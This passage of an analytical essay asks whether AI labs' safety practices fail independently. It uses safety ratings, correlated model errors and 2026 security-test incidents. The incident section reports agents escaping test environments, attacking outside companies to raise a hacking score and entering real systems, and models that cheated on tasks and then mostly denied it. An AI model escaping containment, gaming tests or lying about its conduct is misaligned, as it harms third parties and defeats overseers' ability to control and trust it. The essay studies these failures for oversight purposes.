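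A minimum standard can also reduce variety if labs do only what it requires. In Varian's model, no party takes more care than the legal standard requires, because extra care costs money and can't make up for a less careful party elsewhere. Labs have other reasons to do more, such as attracting staff and customers, but if those reasons proved too weak, no lab would do enough to show that the standard was too low. Regulators could guard against this by requiring each lab to run some tests of its own design besides the common ones, and to publish the results.

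## How different the labs are in practice

Whether the labs fail independently or together matters only if they were fairly independent to begin with. Ratings of their safety work suggest that they differ a great deal, but measurements of their models' mistakes and a run of security incidents in 2026 suggest that they differ less.

### Ratings of the labs' safety work

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index came out in July and was still the latest edition in early December. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale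 from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The table also gives the scores from the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. "Current harms" covers models' results on safety tests and the harm the models have already done. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Published safety framework | Current harms, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
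|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | No | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | C- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | No | F | F |

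The top three labs kept their order and their scores hardly changed, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point. Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19. The editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators for military use and safety incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. Still, the scores don't show the companies' safety work becoming more alike.

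The labs' promises did move in the same direction. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, so the retreat appears to extend beyond Anthropic's rewrite. How far OpenAI retreated depends partly on what one counts, because it kept its promise to halt at the Critical threshold, but the experts objected to its competitor clause. Meta's change was mixed, since its April 2026 framework covered more dangers than the old one, but the experts judged that it also retreated on pausing. The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the pauses later that year.

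The institute isn't a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. This may make all the grades harsher, but it wouldn't obviously change the ranking.

Mistral objects to the ranking, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, even though businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about well-meaning customers, but an attacker can leave the controls out. Missing paperwork may also not be the only problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

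A bigger difficulty is that some companies disclose more than others. Five of the nine answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they also had the four lowest scores. Some of the gap in the ratings may therefore reflect differences in the companies' openness rather than in their safety practices.

The companies also share weaknesses that the overall scores don't show. None got more than a D+ for existential safety. None had run controlled trials of how much the models in the index could help people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. The experts also thought companies paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release. The best-rated lab could therefore miss some of the same dangers as the worst-rated one.

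### Promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept eight voluntary commitments made in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

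The companies met 53% of the indicators on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Most of this spread was between the leading AI developers and the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23.

Companies with such similar totals can have different weaknesses. Anthropic got a point for a programme to detect insider threats, and Google got one for giving its trust and safety teams real authority, but OpenAI got neither. So the leading labs had some useful variety. But eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, showed no public evidence of meeting any of the three indicators for protection against theft, and no company met all three.

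Neither set of scores directly measures decoupling, the gap between a company's policy and its practice. Companies choose what to publish, and the raters mostly had to take their documents at face value. A company can get full marks for describing a procedure that its staff ignore, and no points for excellent security that it keeps secret. Wang and colleagues gave credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound to companies that produced neither.

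The institute's index contains some more direct signs that written commitments and practice are decoupled. xAI had published a framework but got an F for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework and each got a C-. The experts also found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their policies. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, for example, but the company enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. If written promises are a poor guide to practice, labs whose promises have converged may still behave quite differently.

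Testing the models themselves avoids some of this problem. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's each broke for under $300. Google DeepMind came third in the institute's index and xAI seventh, so their very different ratings didn't predict a difference in this test.

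### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Organisations that work separately can still make the same mistakes, as software engineers learned decades ago. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions and use the answer most of them give. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a thousand. If their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority will be wrong once in a thousand, as often as a single version.

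In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a few kinds of fault accounted for most of the joint failures.

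The programmers could make the same mistakes without copying one another, because people with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way and some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Later work by Hatton suggested that several versions of a program can still be usefully more reliable than one, even if they aren't fully independent.

AI labs also share starting points, including METR's original proposal, the Seoul commitments and many widely used tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the related point that when AI models check a program, they all judge it against a specification they didn't write and can't question, however many models there are. The labs' safety frameworks could similarly share a gap that comes from their common starting points.

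### Shared mistakes in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

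More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. After allowing for accuracy, two models in the smaller group agreed on their mistakes only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Switching to another company's model therefore added little variety.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. The measure builds on this formula:

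(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, the result is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.09 ÷ 0.18), or 0.5. Independent models would score 0, and models that succeed and fail on exactly the same questions would score 1.

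Goel and colleagues refined the formula to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Similarities between labs' models matter for safety because developers increasingly use AI to check AI. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, though the Llama model was more accurate. A lab that asks a rival's model to check its work may get a less independent opinion than it expects.

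Some of the similarity may come from the questions and not the models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) repeated this kind of analysis but accounted for each question's difficulty. The correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. To see why, suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting each hard question right. Each model is wrong on 20% of the test. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 4% of the questions, but they are both wrong on 8%.

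This doesn't prove that the models are independent. A question may look hard only because every model in the study has the same weakness, and Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was the case. The distinction matters less for catastrophic risk than for the theory, because if a danger is hard for every lab to spot, they may all miss it, even if they have nothing else in common.

Comparing models in pairs can also make a larger group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong (3.3%). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.11%, a thirtieth of that. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company's family. With only 16 such questions, the 3.3% is a rough estimate. But if labs are similar in this way, two of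 them could seem fairly independent most of the time and still share rare blind spots that would cause every lab to fail at once.

Even when one model is right, people may not know which one to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Similarly, if one lab correctly warned of a danger and four others found nothing, a government that went with the majority would ignore the warning.

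Combining models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared 12 models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model. But voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no combination beat the best single model.

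Estimates for particular labs vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts of 568 real events by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This probably overstates how alike the models were, because Spiro measured all three against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who said roughly 50% every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they reasoned very differently.

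*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in its comparison, while the other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The comparison covered only 62 tasks, but it suggests that two leading labs can build models with largely different weaknesses.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

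Those studies mostly used exam questions, forecasts and computer programs, but the security incidents of 2026 were actual safety failures. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and, according to Axios, attacked outside companies to raise their score on a hacking test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done so too, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

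These four labs had made different promises, and their scores in the July index ranged from 2.66 to 1.32, yet all had the same general kind of failure. Their promises could hardly have made much difference, because they mostly concern what a lab must do before it releases a model, and these failures happened during the testing itself.

The way labs test hacking ability may have been a common cause. Testers give a model something to attack and rely on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems. They may also remove some of the model's usual restraints, as OpenAI does. If the environment has a gap, a capable and persistent model may find it. Any lab that tests this way runs the same risk, even if it has never seen another lab's procedures.

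The immediate causes differed, however. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that should have contained them. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Stronger containment might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic if its testers had still left internet access on.

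The labs' models may also have behaved similarly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. One organisation ran these tests, so differences between the labs' own testing procedures can't explain the result. Labs commonly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which could teach all the models to look for shortcuts.

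Although every model cheated, models can differ greatly in how often they do it. OpenAI's own tests, for example, found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in how often they attacked the surrounding security systems.

The timing of the disclosures is weak evidence of a common cause. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, but OpenAI's announcement may have prompted other labs to search their records. The disclosures would then have come close together even if the incidents had happened months apart.

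A shared testing practice probably made all these incidents possible, but nobody has shown that it mattered more than the models' own tendencies. Researchers could find out by running every lab's model in a copy of every lab's test environment, with the copies disconnected from the real internet. The main problem would be the environments if all the models escaped from one and none escaped from another, or a particular lab's model if it escaped from every environment and the other models escaped from none.

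### The missing measurement

On present evidence, labs that make different promises don't reliably fail in different ways. They differ considerably in how well they carry out the same practices, but less in what they overlook. The labs had some variety to lose when their promises converged, though probably less than you would expect from the number of labs.

Published safety tests can't show how much the labs differ in practice, because they usually rate one model at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduced an index of how reliably each model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will get past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

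If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 0.08% of attempts would work on both. If every attempt that worked on Astra also worked on Gemini, the figure would be 1.4%, more than 17 times as high. The published rates are consistent with either figure. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data, but it could publish how often the same attack works on several labs' models without revealing the attacks.

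That would still measure only the models, but Knight and Leveson's method could also test the people who decide whether a model is safe. An outside evaluator could build 100 models, each with a different hidden danger, and ask the safety teams of five labs to examine them separately. If each team missed 10% of the dangers and their misses were independent, the chance that any of the 100 dangers got past all five teams would be only about 0.1%. If even one did, that would be strong evidence that the labs share a blind spot, or that some dangers are too hard for any of them to find.
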